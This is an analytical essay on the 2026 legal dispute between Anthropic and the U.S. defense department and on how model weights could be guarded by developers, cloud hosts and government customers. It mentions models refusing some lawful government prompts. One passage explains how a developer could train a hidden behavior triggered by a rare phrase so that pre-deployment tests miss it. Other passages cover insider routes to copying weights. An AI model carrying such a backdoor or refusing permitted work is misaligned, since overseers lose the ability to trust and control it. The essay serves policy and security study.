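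If Michael's account of that meeting is accurate, his objection is reasonable, since a unit in combat can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the limit existed only in a contract, so a commander who went ahead without calling would have risked a dispute with a supplier, although Claude might also have refused the task because of its training.

The case for customer control doesn't depend on Anthropic's intentions. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he criticized the California court for underrating the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI tool can restrict lawful uses of it. He accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but he objected to a company supplying a critical tool and keeping a say in how the military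 uses it.

A supplier's ordinary safeguards can interrupt legitimate government work, which gives this argument some support. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The department repeatedly cited the refusals as a reason for distrust, but they are very weak evidence of sabotage, and the California court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence. Fixing such a problem would probably take longer on an air-gapped network, where the customer might have to wait for a replacement model.

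### The California ruling: no access after deployment

On August 27, 2026, the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once the model is running in a national security system, contrary to the department's most alarming claim. Anthropic had submitted declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the department offered nothing to rebut them. A deployed model is static, so it cannot change through use or take in new data from Anthropic.

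The department changed its argument as the case went on. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In a later filing, the department's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude.

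A poisoned version would first have to get past the tests that the department and the cloud providers run on each new model. The department did not dispute that it controls when a future model goes into service. The court concluded that any danger from future models was not urgent enough to justify acting against Anthropic without warning. The department had audited the versions already in use, checking for malicious or unintended software, and did not claim to have found wrongdoing.

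The tests may be less reassuring than the ruling implies, because they rely on prompts that imitate real tasks. A developer could hide a harmful behavior by training the model to show it only after a rare phrase or in unusual circumstances, which the tests might never include. The court accepted the testing because the department had produced no evidence that it was inadequate, so the ruling does not establish that testing would catch a determined saboteur.

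However, this weakness applies to every supplier. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court observed that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. If hidden training is the problem, excluding one developer and signing up several others doesn't solve it. The department would need better tests, or the ability to switch quickly between models.

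The court also had reason to doubt that the department feared sabotage. The department's security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the usage limits were already in place. On March 4, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. This evidence weakens the department's case against Anthropic but not the general argument for operational control, because a government can reasonably want independence even from suppliers it trusts.

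The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law, Section 3252 of Title 10, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The court also found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

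The court said the department was free to choose its AI vendor and to end its contracts lawfully. The ruling gave Anthropic no right to stay on the department's networks, and in that sense the customer's control over what it runs was never in doubt.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling: influence through training

The department had also excluded Claude under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged that order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it two to one on September 25. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that FASCSA defines supply chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

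Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

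On this reasoning, it doesn't matter that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the majority thought training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access afterward. This fits the facts better than Michael's memo did, because a developer can decide during training what a model will refuse to do on a classified network without ever connecting to that network.

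The two courts describe Claude's limits differently. The California court called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. Katsas relied on the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be true, because training can make a model refuse whole types of request but cannot make it check whether a particular military task complies with a contract. The model might therefore refuse some customer requests that the contract allows and carry out others that the contract forbids.

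The majority's definition of manipulation is very broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so by the panel's logic OpenAI is manipulating its product too. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic was that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term, although with limits of its own. The law firm writing on Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and usage restrictions can all qualify as manipulation if they threaten functions the government needs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had filed a brief for Anthropic, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

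The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions because the laws were different. The definitions do differ, but the courts also disagreed about the same events. The California court found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the department's actions, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the exclusion responded to the company's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to its advocacy. The majority treated the department's failure to give advance notice as a harmless error and accepted that no milder measure would be enough. The California court, in the Section 3252 case, found procedural errors that were not harmless and no sign that the department had considered milder measures.

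Deference to the military probably accounts for part of the difference. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both are reasons for caution about any large language model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

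Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and she seems to have disagreed with the majority about the central issue, whether FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk covers a supplier that openly restricts its own product. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" that definition, but that was the majority's view, so the summary has almost certainly dropped the word "not". Bloomberg Government's report that she strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing supports that reading.

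Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since appeals courts grant few such petitions. The FASCSA exclusion remains in force, and so does the California court's permanent injunction against the other designation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

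### What a developer without access cannot do

Both courts had to decide whether Anthropic was a danger to the department, and neither was asked whether the department and its hosts were guarding Anthropic's weights properly. The facts about access matter to both questions, because the connection that would let a supplier interfere with a model could also help the supplier protect the weights.

A developer with no access cannot detect a theft on its own. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records, and nothing in the California court's account suggests that the company receives logs from the machines that store the weights. If an administrator copied the weight file, Anthropic would find out only if the host or the department noticed and told the company.

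Such a developer also cannot cut off a copy by revoking a key. The California court didn't discuss encryption keys, but it found that Anthropic cannot shut Claude down. If Anthropic held a key that the system needed each time it loaded the weights, the company could stop the model at the next restart by withholding it, so Anthropic probably holds no such key. Whoever holds the keys decides whether a compromised machine can load the weights again.

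The developer also cannot see whether its model has been deleted. While the department was removing Claude, it asked contractors to certify to the government only that they were not using Anthropic's products. The exclusion also applies contract by contract. According to the summary on Mondaq, a contractor that complies fully may still use Anthropic's products in unrelated commercial work. None of these rules requires anyone to show Anthropic that the copies of Claude Gov have been deleted.

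The courts directly addressed remote access, shutdown, training and the approval of new versions. The California court did not address theft, key revocation or proof of deletion, and the legal summaries of the D.C. Circuit's opinion report no ruling on them. The rulings do not settle who must handle these matters, but they establish that, for Claude, the developer could not handle them alone.

The department may want control of the model without the duties that come with custody. The California court describes the emails between Michael and Amodei from December to March as being about surveillance, autonomous weapons and contract wording, with no mention of who would guard the weights. This doesn't prove that the department rejects the job, since the hosts' contracts may already assign it and a dispute over usage wouldn't necessarily bring it up. But if the supplier has to stay out, only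 the host and the customer can guard the weights, and a government that insists on keeping the supplier out should accept its share of that duty.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make some protections harder to negotiate. If a developer asked for a revocable key to stop thieves, the department could answer that the key would also let the developer stop the model during an operation, and that the developer's motive is irrelevant under FASCSA. The court has not decided such a case, and a contract the department signed willingly would be easier to defend than a demand it had refused, but a developer's lawyers would now have to consider the risk.

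Other protections are compatible with customer control. The department could promise to report a suspected leak, send the developer a record of who has copied the weight file, and certify deletion when a contract ends. The access record might need editing, since it could show how many sites run the model. None of these measures would let the developer read a prompt, change an answer or switch anything off, so the department's argument for operational control is no reason to refuse them.

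## The case for the host carrying duties through accreditation

The case for the host starts with the security that cloud providers already have in place. A provider with a classified region has guarded buildings, cleared administrators and a team that watches the logs, and government assessors have examined all of these. The same guards and monitoring cover a developer's model from the first day it runs in that region, so nobody has to create a separate security regime for AI.

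Staffing is another reason to give duties to the host. At the July 2026 conference where Dave Raley listed the work that every cloud arrangement requires, Gordon Deng of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that an agency that keeps more control over its infrastructure must also employ people to secure and run it, MeriTalk reported. Officials also discussed the risk that an agency might not be able to see how a provider handles the work it takes over. Raley replied that a provider can show customers what it is doing and "give them telemetry if they need it". His own program offers this kind of service to the Marine Corps, so he has reason to be optimistic. He was also talking about customers, and a developer that isn't the host's customer would have to negotiate for the same information.

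Accreditation also gives the host something to lose. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires a provisional authorization for any commercial cloud service that the defense department uses at IL6. DISA can revoke the authorization if the provider neglects its security duties, and losing it may put the provider in breach of contract. DISA calls revocation an extreme measure and would first try to fix the problem. But revocation would affect all the defense work on that service, so the threat of it probably matters more to a host than a complaint from one developer.

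### How a system inherits controls

Government systems have to meet a long list of security controls from SP 800-53, a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control inheritance lets a system rely on a control that another party has already implemented and had assessed. Suppose an Army supply office wants a model to summarize Secret reports, and a cloud provider offers one in its IL6 region.

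The office first categorizes its own system by how much harm would follow if someone read the information without permission, altered it or made it unavailable. The category determines the baseline, the set of controls the system must meet.

Next, the office reads the provider's customer responsibility matrix. *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021) describes the matrix for cloud.gov, a federal government platform. It is a spreadsheet that lists each control in the low and moderate baselines and shows whether cloud.gov handles it, the customer handles it or they share it. It also shows which controls customers can inherit fully and which only in part. The Army office would fully inherit the guards at the data center, but it would decide which soldiers get accounts. The office and the provider would share logging, with the provider recording activity on the machines and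 the office reviewing what its own users do.

An independent assessor then tests the controls. In its template for High systems, FedRAMP makes the provider responsible for ensuring that an inheritable control meets federal requirements, and the assessor must confirm that customers can inherit it. The agency must implement, document and test whatever the matrix assigns to it. Providers can also inherit controls, but only from FedRAMP-authorized services. A provider that relies on an unauthorized company for a control remains fully responsible for it, even though the other company does the work. Some things cannot be inherited. For example, an older FedRAMP template requires every provider to describe its own written security policies.

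Inheritance can involve several companies. DISA gives the example of company A, whose application runs on company B's cloud in company C's data center. A inherits B's failures as well as B's compliance, and A's application still needs its own assessment. Whichever company holds the defense contract is responsible for the whole arrangement's compliance. Under this rule, if Palantir held the contract when it offered Claude on AWS's cloud, Palantir was also responsible for AWS's compliance.

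The process ends with two decisions. DISA reviews the assessor's report and grants a provisional authorization if it decides the service is secure enough for a given impact level. The Army office's authorizing official then decides whether to accept the risk of putting the office's information on that service. People have often confused these two kinds of approval. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" so that nobody mistakes it for an agency's authorization to operate.

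A developer that isn't the provider has no formal part in this process. FedRAMP tells assessors to write their summaries for FedRAMP and agency customers, covering what they examined, what failed and what risks remain. These are the facts a developer would most want before handing over its weights, but it would need the host or the agency to share them.

### What IL6 adds to FedRAMP High

DISA starts with FedRAMP High for IL6 and adds its own controls and stricter settings, known as FedRAMP+. It also adds controls from CNSSI 1253, which sets requirements for national security systems, and from the classified overlay, an overlay being a set of changes that adapts a baseline to a particular use. The resulting requirements are designed for systems where a loss of confidentiality or integrity would do serious damage. DISA tests availability only against the FedRAMP baseline, so a customer that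 needs stronger availability requirements has to write them into the contract.

Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that most of the FedRAMP+ controls for IL5, the highest unclassified level, also apply at IL6. The most visible changes at IL6 are to the building and the network. The provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to the service and keep it separate from its other clouds. The infrastructure must also be in a facility approved for classified work, a requirement that STIG Viewer's *V-259887* (2025) lists at high severity. Users connect through SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or another approved circuit. Only a provider under contract to a federal department or agency may offer an IL6 service.

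These physical rules do a lot to protect the weights. An intruder in the provider's commercial cloud has no ordinary route into the IL6 cloud, and few people can get near the machines. But DISA's list of eligible IL6 customers includes other federal agencies, as well as contractors that run Secret systems for the department, so many tenants may share the cloud that holds the weights.

Much less is public about IL7. DISA's guide covers classifications only up to Secret and has no Impact Level 7. According to the guide, other department policies cover anything above Secret, and the intelligence agencies offer approved cloud services there. In Edwards's account, Oracle also numbers its environments only up to Impact Level 6. A developer can read most of DISA's requirements for an IL6 host before delivering anything, but for IL7 it would need cleared staff to read the requirements or would have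 to take the host's word.

### Eight controls applied to weights

The table shows how eight controls from NIST's catalog apply to a model that a host offers as a managed service in a classified cloud. The division of work is typical, but a given provider's matrix may differ.

| Control | What it requires | Who normally does it | Does it protect the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-12, keys | Rules for creating, storing, distributing and destroying keys | Host runs the key service; customer may manage keys for its own data | Only if the weights have their own key and few people can use it |
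| SC-28, data at rest | Protection for stored information that the organization specifies | Host encrypts storage; customer chooses some settings | Yes against a stolen disk; little against an administrator |
| AU-6, log review | Regular searches of the logs for unusual activity | Host for the machines; customer for its users | Only if reviewers look for copying of the weights |
| SI-2, flaw repair | Finding, testing and installing fixes | Host for the platform; customer for its own applications | Indirectly, by closing routes a thief could use |
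| PE-3, physical access | Checks at the door, entry records, escorts for visitors | Host, or customer if the machines are in its building | Yes against outsiders |
| MP-6, sanitization | Erasing or destroying storage media before disposal or reuse | Host | Yes, but not for copies on disks still in service |
| IR-6, incident reporting | Staff report suspected incidents; the organization tells the authorities | Host and customer each report | Mainly government information |
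| CM-3, change control | Reviewing, approving and recording changes | Host for the platform; customer for its own system | Against tampering, much less against copying |

NIST leaves blanks in many of these controls for the organization to fill in, such as how often to review the logs or which stored information to protect. Whether a control covers the weights often depends on what the host or customer writes there.

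Physical controls protect model weights along with every other file in the building. Guards keep intruders away from all of them, and nobody can recover weights from a shredded disk. Encrypting stored data protects the weights if someone steals a drive, but it does little against an administrator, because the system decrypts files for any account with permission to read them. The duty to sanitize a disk arises when the host discards, releases or reuses it, so a host could comply fully while an old copy of a model stays on a backup server that nobody has retired.

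The host could satisfy SC-12 with one carefully managed key for an entire storage system, but then a service that can read the agency's documents might be able to decrypt the weights as well. A developer would want a separate key for the weights, with its own short list of users. SC-12 permits this but doesn't require it.

Log review has a similar problem. The host's analysts might search for failed logins and large downloads of Secret documents. A nightly job that copies the weights to a backup server would look routine to them, and so would an insider who imitated it. The host could treat every read of the weight file as an event to investigate, but it would need the developer's help to set sensible thresholds.

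Patching helps protect whatever a thief is after, provided the host meets its deadlines. Change control (CM-3) helps less than it appears to. One of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) that draw on CM-3 is that the provider logs and monitors modifications to its service, which should catch someone who swaps in an altered model. But suppose the host proposes a second backup site so that the service can survive a fire. The reviewers could approve and record the change, following the control exactly, and so create another copy of the weights to steal without having to ask the developer.

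Incident reporting is the least useful of the eight to the developer because the reports usually go to government bodies. NIST's moderate and high baselines do include an enhancement, IR-6(3), under which an organization gives incident information to the supplier of an affected product. A developer could argue that it is the supplier of the model, but it is doubtful that this would get it a prompt and useful warning from a classified network.

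### Whose losses set the level

The main weakness in the host's case arises at the start of the process, when the customer decides how much protection its system needs. DISA's impact levels depend partly on how much losing the information would harm "organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals", and the organization here is a government one. GSA's *Cloud Security*, from the agency that manages much of the government's purchasing, likewise bases a service's impact level on the federal government's requirements. A developer's own loss from a leak would count only to the extent that it also hurt the agency.

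As a result, the same weights can receive very different protection in different offices. A public affairs office that uses a model to edit press releases can choose one of the lowest levels, because its information is public. The same model on a Secret network gets guards, clearances and dedicated machines. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights would go after the public affairs office's copy.

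A defender of accreditation could answer that this matters less at IL6, where the host applies strict controls to everything on the system, whether or not the weights have their own rating. That answer is mostly right about outside attackers, but it is less convincing about the host's own administrators, who have passed the background checks and have legitimate reasons to handle the files.

The agency could also rate the weights as its own mission information, because an enemy with a stolen copy could harm government operations. DISA's definitions seem to allow this. But an authorizing official would have to choose to do it, and might reasonably conclude that the leak of a model that millions of people already use commercially would reveal no secrets. The argument is stronger for a version the developer trained specifically for national security work.

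### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST has been developing overlays to adapt its controls to AI, and published a concept paper in August 2025. It renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order had directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. This is promising because it would make the weights something to protect in their own right.

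Progress has been slow. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) planned five volumes and expected to have drafts of the first two by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. As of October 20, the project page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The outline also covers the wrong kind of system for this purpose. It deals with predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine breakdowns or screens job applicants. NIST assumes these systems have moderate impact and already meet its moderate baseline, which is well short of what a host needs for FedRAMP High or IL6. NIST plans to revisit that assumption after hearing from reviewers.

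The outline lists three of the table's eight controls, AU-6, CM-3 and SC-28, as candidates for inclusion but doesn't yet explain how to adapt them. The other five, SC-12, SI-2, PE-3, MP-6 and IR-6, don't appear, although NIST says the list is incomplete. The most relevant entry is SC-7(10), a control against exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system). NIST wants boundary protections to stop the deployed model's algorithms and data structures from leaking "as a function of application usage". Most of the discussion of this entry concerns outsiders who learn about a model or its training data by feeding it carefully chosen inputs, not administrators who copy the weight file.

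Other entries in the outline would help more against insiders. NIST suggests limiting each automated account to specific model files and computing resources, and it wants monitoring tools to track all activity around a deployed model. A host that adopted both would be much more likely to notice an unusual copy.

The volumes that matter most for hosted frontier models, particularly those on generative AI and on security controls for developers, are still to come. For developers, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes matching the SP 800-53 controls to an existing list of "critical-for-security model artifacts", but adds "resources pending". Adoption may be uneven even after publication. NIST invites organizations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so a host could ignore the overlays unless DISA, FedRAMP or a contract required them. The 2026 defense act, which directs the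 Pentagon to write a security framework for AI, could lead to such a requirement.

### FedRAMP's reforms

FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026. The new rules took effect on July 4, and enforcement begins in January 2027. The Low, Moderate and High labels became Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A serves providers working toward a higher class. FedRAMP explains in *What's Changing in 2026* that each agency must still set the impact level of its own system, while the class now describes the cloud service separately. This separation could help a developer a little, because the developer could require Class D hosting for its model even if the agency's documents were not sensitive.

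FedScoop (2026) reported that FedRAMP plans to pilot 20x, its newer and more automated process, at the top level, Class D, in the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027. Until then, hosts of the most sensitive unclassified work will use the older process, which stops accepting new applicants in June 2027. DISA's January 2025 guide still refers to FedRAMP High, and it isn't clear how much of FedRAMP's rewrite will carry over to IL6.

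For the weights, the more important change is in what assessors examine. In a 2025 draft, FedRAMP proposed excluding anything that neither handles federal information nor is likely to affect its security. The final version, in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), applies the same test to "federal customer data". Weights are probably in scope, because a sabotaged model could expose or corrupt what an agency types into it. But the assessor would then be concerned with the model's effect on the agency's data, which is unharmed if someone quietly copies the weights. Similarly, a host that uses another company's product must document how it limits the risk to federal customer data, but the scope rules don't require it to document the risk to the other company.

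The proposed definition of federal customer data appears to treat identical model weights differently depending on who supplies them. According to LogicGate, a compliance software company, the definition covers information that an agency or its users "upload, store, or supply" to a cloud service. If an agency licenses a model and loads it onto rented machines, the weights appear to fit that description and would get the full protection of the rules. If the host offers the same model as a finished service, the weights are the host's or the developer's and don't fit. This difference suggests that the definition was not written with weights in mind.

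Other parts of the new rules lean the same way:

- FedRAMP (2026) allows security categories to vary within a service according to the information each part handles or affects. A server that only stores weights could end up in a lower category than the servers next to it.
- The parties that count as affected by an incident are all federal entities, under the definitions in FedRAMP (2026). A developer whose weights leaked would not be among them.
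- Software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's own systems, outside any shared-responsibility arrangement, is not subject to FedRAMP at all. A model that an agency runs in its own building could fall under this exclusion.

FedRAMP has given hosts more freedom to fill the gap themselves by removing most of the values it used to write into the blanks in NIST's controls. It now expects providers to choose their own. A host that wanted developers' business could use those blanks to list the weight files as information to encrypt under a separate key, and to set a short interval for reviewing who has read them. Nothing requires a host to do this, and another host could choose looser values.

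The customer can require the same things. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), the companion guide for customers, includes a table of security controls to address in the contract with the provider. An agency could add terms on weights to that contract, but it would be negotiating and probably paying for protection that mostly benefits the developer.

A host may also describe extra safeguards for the weights in a supplement to its FedRAMP package. FedRAMP requires the host to mark that material clearly and will not certify the resources it describes. An agency could read about the safeguards, but neither the agency nor the developer could rely on them as tested, inheritable controls, and the developer would again have only the host's promise.

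## The case for joint custody, modeled on government key handling

Joint custody would prevent any one organization from releasing or copying the weights alone. A host's administrator who wanted to put a model on a second backup server would need approval from someone at the developer or the agency, and the developer and agency would need approval for their own copies too. The developer would no longer have to take the host's word about how it handles copies, and the government would not have to give a supplier sole control of a system its operations depend on.

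The precedent is communications security (COMSEC), the government system for issuing, guarding, accounting for and destroying cryptographic keys and equipment. COMSEC rules protect small, valuable secrets that many people must handle, any of whom might be careless or disloyal.

### How COMSEC custody works

COMSEC separates holding a key from deciding who may use it. The account manager, called the custodian in older instructions, receives, stores and issues keys and keeps the records, but can't decide to add a user to a cryptonet, a group of users who communicate with the same keys. That decision belongs to the controlling authority, the commander of the organization that sets up and runs the cryptonet. The commander, who doesn't need the combination to the account manager's safe, decides which units get a key and, if it may have leaked, whether everyone must switch to a new one.

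Much of the public detail comes from old military instructions, so some forms and job titles have probably changed. But inspectors still check that a named person is responsible. Under a June 2026 checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), they look for a letter appointing the custodian or for someone who has signed for keys from another account.

Suppose a courier delivers a printed Top Secret key to a base. The account manager checks the package against its paperwork, signs for it and returns a receipt to the sender. The Navy's manual, *EKMS-1E* (2017), covers the standard accounting report, form SF-153, and minimum page checks, which would reveal a missing page. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* requires the office that needs the key to have already appointed a responsible officer and at least one alternate by letter. One of them signs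 for the key and becomes accountable for it.

For Top Secret keys, the U.S. Air Force also requires two-person integrity, so nobody may handle a key alone. The same rule covers the equipment that generates these keys. Even the account manager can't open the container without a second authorized person. The Army's command in Europe, USAREUR, has staff write "RED" and "BLUE" on the container's check sheet, and each team initials its side for the control it is responsible for.

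The U.S. Army requires units to inventory keys at each change of shift, every day, or just before someone locks the container, depending on how the keys are stored. If a key moves to another account, the two account managers record the transfer and the new one signs for it. Staff must destroy a key immediately once a newer one replaces it, although a commander can allow up to 72 hours, but only if no facilities are available after working hours. A witness watches the destruction, and the unit records it. Commanding officers also make spot checks, and the *EKMS for COs Handbook* has separate checklists for receipts and transfers, for inventories, and for destruction.

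Private companies already take part in this system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), if a contract involves accountable COMSEC material, the contracting officer tells the company it must set up an account. The company then nominates US citizens on its staff as account manager and alternate. A host with defense contracts may therefore have people who know the routine. With weights, however, the government would be accounting to a company for the company's property, which reverses the usual relationship.

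Such accounting would have helped when the defense department stopped using Claude. If the department and its contractors had signed for each copy of Claude Gov, they would have had a list of copies to delete and a witnessed record of each deletion.

### Proposals for AI weights

No developer, host or government body appears to have published detailed rules for joint custody of weights by all three parties. Existing proposals mostly require two people within one organization.

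Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. It described a design in which "no person has persistent access to production-critical environments" and employees ask a coworker for temporary access. It also suggested governments could require this of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from.

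That requirement would make theft by a lone insider harder at every company it covered. But the second person is a coworker, so two of the host's employees could still approve a new copy without asking the developer. *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that Anthropic has since adopted "two-party authorization for model weight access" as one of more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Such a rule inside Anthropic does little to protect copies on its cloud hosts' machines, the weakness Habryka pointed to.

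The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues is the closest to COMSEC. They create the role of weight custodian, vetted at SenL-5, the highest of five staff vetting levels, and write that "at least one SenL-5 custodian must participate in dual authorization for weight operations". Two authorized people must be present at all times in the areas that hold the protected systems, and a custodian must escort everyone else, including vendors. Custodians repeat their screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on their work after they leave.

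Thiergart and colleagues want technology to enforce dual authorization, either by splitting a cryptographic secret or by requiring several approvals in software. They consider this especially important because a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. But their rules are for a single AI company and don't divide the approvals among a developer, a host and a customer.

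### An illustration of quorum approval

A quorum rule sets how many parties must approve before a system can decrypt the weights. Secret sharing is one way to enforce it. For a two-of-three rule, software draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key, and gives each party a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require all three parties, the software uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

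The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each party in a given year, and each party is reachable 95% of the time when someone needs to load the model. Suppose also that compromises are independent across parties, as is availability.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the attacker can open the weights | Chance that the parties can open them when needed |
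|---|---|---|
| Any one party | 5.9% | 99.99% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 85.7% |

If any party can open the weights alone, the attacker fails only if none of the three is compromised, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Under the two-of-three rule, the attacker must compromise exactly two parties or all three, so the chance is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. If all three are required, the chance is 0.02³. The last column uses the same formulas with 0.95 in place of 0.02.

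On these figures, letting any two of the three parties open the weights together looks like the best compromise. It makes theft about fifty times less likely than letting any one party open them alone, and legitimate access still fails less than once in a hundred attempts. Requiring all three would make theft far less likely still, but about one legitimate attempt in seven would fail because a party was unreachable, which a military customer would be unlikely to accept.

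The 95% figure accounts for parties that can't be reached but not for parties that refuse. Under an all-three rule, a developer could withhold its approval at the next restart, which is the kind of "operational veto" Emil Michael objected to. A two-of-three rule removes that veto, but it lets the host and the customer open or copy the weights without the developer. The host may depend on the customer for much of its business, so it might not be willing to refuse the customer's request.

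A better arrangement might use different rules for different actions. The parties could approve a set of machines in advance and let the customer restart the model on them without asking anyone. Copying the weights to a new site or exporting them could require approval from all three parties. The developer would then have a say over where its weights go but couldn't interrupt an operation. The customer would need to get spare sites approved before a crisis, since it might not have time once one began.

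### Why compromises are not independent

The very low figures in the table hold only if an attacker must succeed separately against each party. All three might use the same model of approval device, so a single flaw in it could expose all of them. The developer's and customer's approval software might also run on the host's machines, where an attacker who controlled the host could forge their approvals. An intelligence service that wanted the weights would target all the approvers and use what it learned from the first to deceive the others.

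Even a modest overlap in the parties' weaknesses removes most of the benefit. If each party's risk is still 2%, but half of it comes from one flaw that would expose all three at once, the attacker's chance of success is about 1% whether the rule requires two approvals or three. If three are required, that is more than a thousand times the figure in the table.

Thiergart and colleagues address a similar problem in network encryption. They require protected data traveling between buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Joint custody could apply this idea by giving each party an approval device from a different manufacturer, on a system the other two don't administer. This would mean more equipment to maintain, and the added complexity would give people more chances to misconfigure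 something.

Human approvers can fail together too. If the host's engineer and the agency's officer have both signed a request, the developer's employee may assume they checked it and sign without reading. The official control text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the danger of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. Rotation would be difficult for a developer with only a few cleared employees at a site.

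### Where the analogy with keys fails

COMSEC planners assume that some keys will leak, so they replace keys often to limit the damage. A new key protects later messages, although an enemy who recorded earlier ones can still read them with the old key. Releasing a new version of a model, by contrast, doesn't stop the stolen version from working.

A thief can also alter the model and pass it on without the developer knowing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the same problem with published weights, which anyone can download. RAND notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a thief may learn how to build a better model.

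Stolen weights lose some of their value over time. RAND reports that among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a competitor could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing power originally needed, so stealing it would save much less. But the stolen copy would keep all the capabilities it had when it was stolen, including any dangerous ones.

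Weights are also larger than keys and stay in use for months. An organization can change a key after a short period, so a thief may have little time to take it while it is valuable. A quorum protects weights only until the system decrypts them. After that, an administrator who can read the accelerators' memory can take the weights without anyone's approval. Joint custody would therefore need two-person rules for work on the running machines, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, or hardware that keeps administrators out of the memory.

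Counting is also less useful for weights. If someone takes a printed key from a safe, the next inventory will show that it is missing, but copying a weight file leaves the original in place. The host can calculate a checksum, a short number that changes if the file does, but a correct checksum doesn't rule out other copies. A signed inventory would track the authorized copies and help the parties delete them later, but finding unauthorized ones would still depend on monitoring.

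COMSEC rules suit the key that decrypts the weights better than they suit the weights. The key is small, people rarely need to handle it, and the parties can replace it if they suspect a leak, provided no one has already copied the weight file. Keeping some account of the weight files is also worthwhile, but the strictest two-person controls would do more good around the key and the machines that use it.

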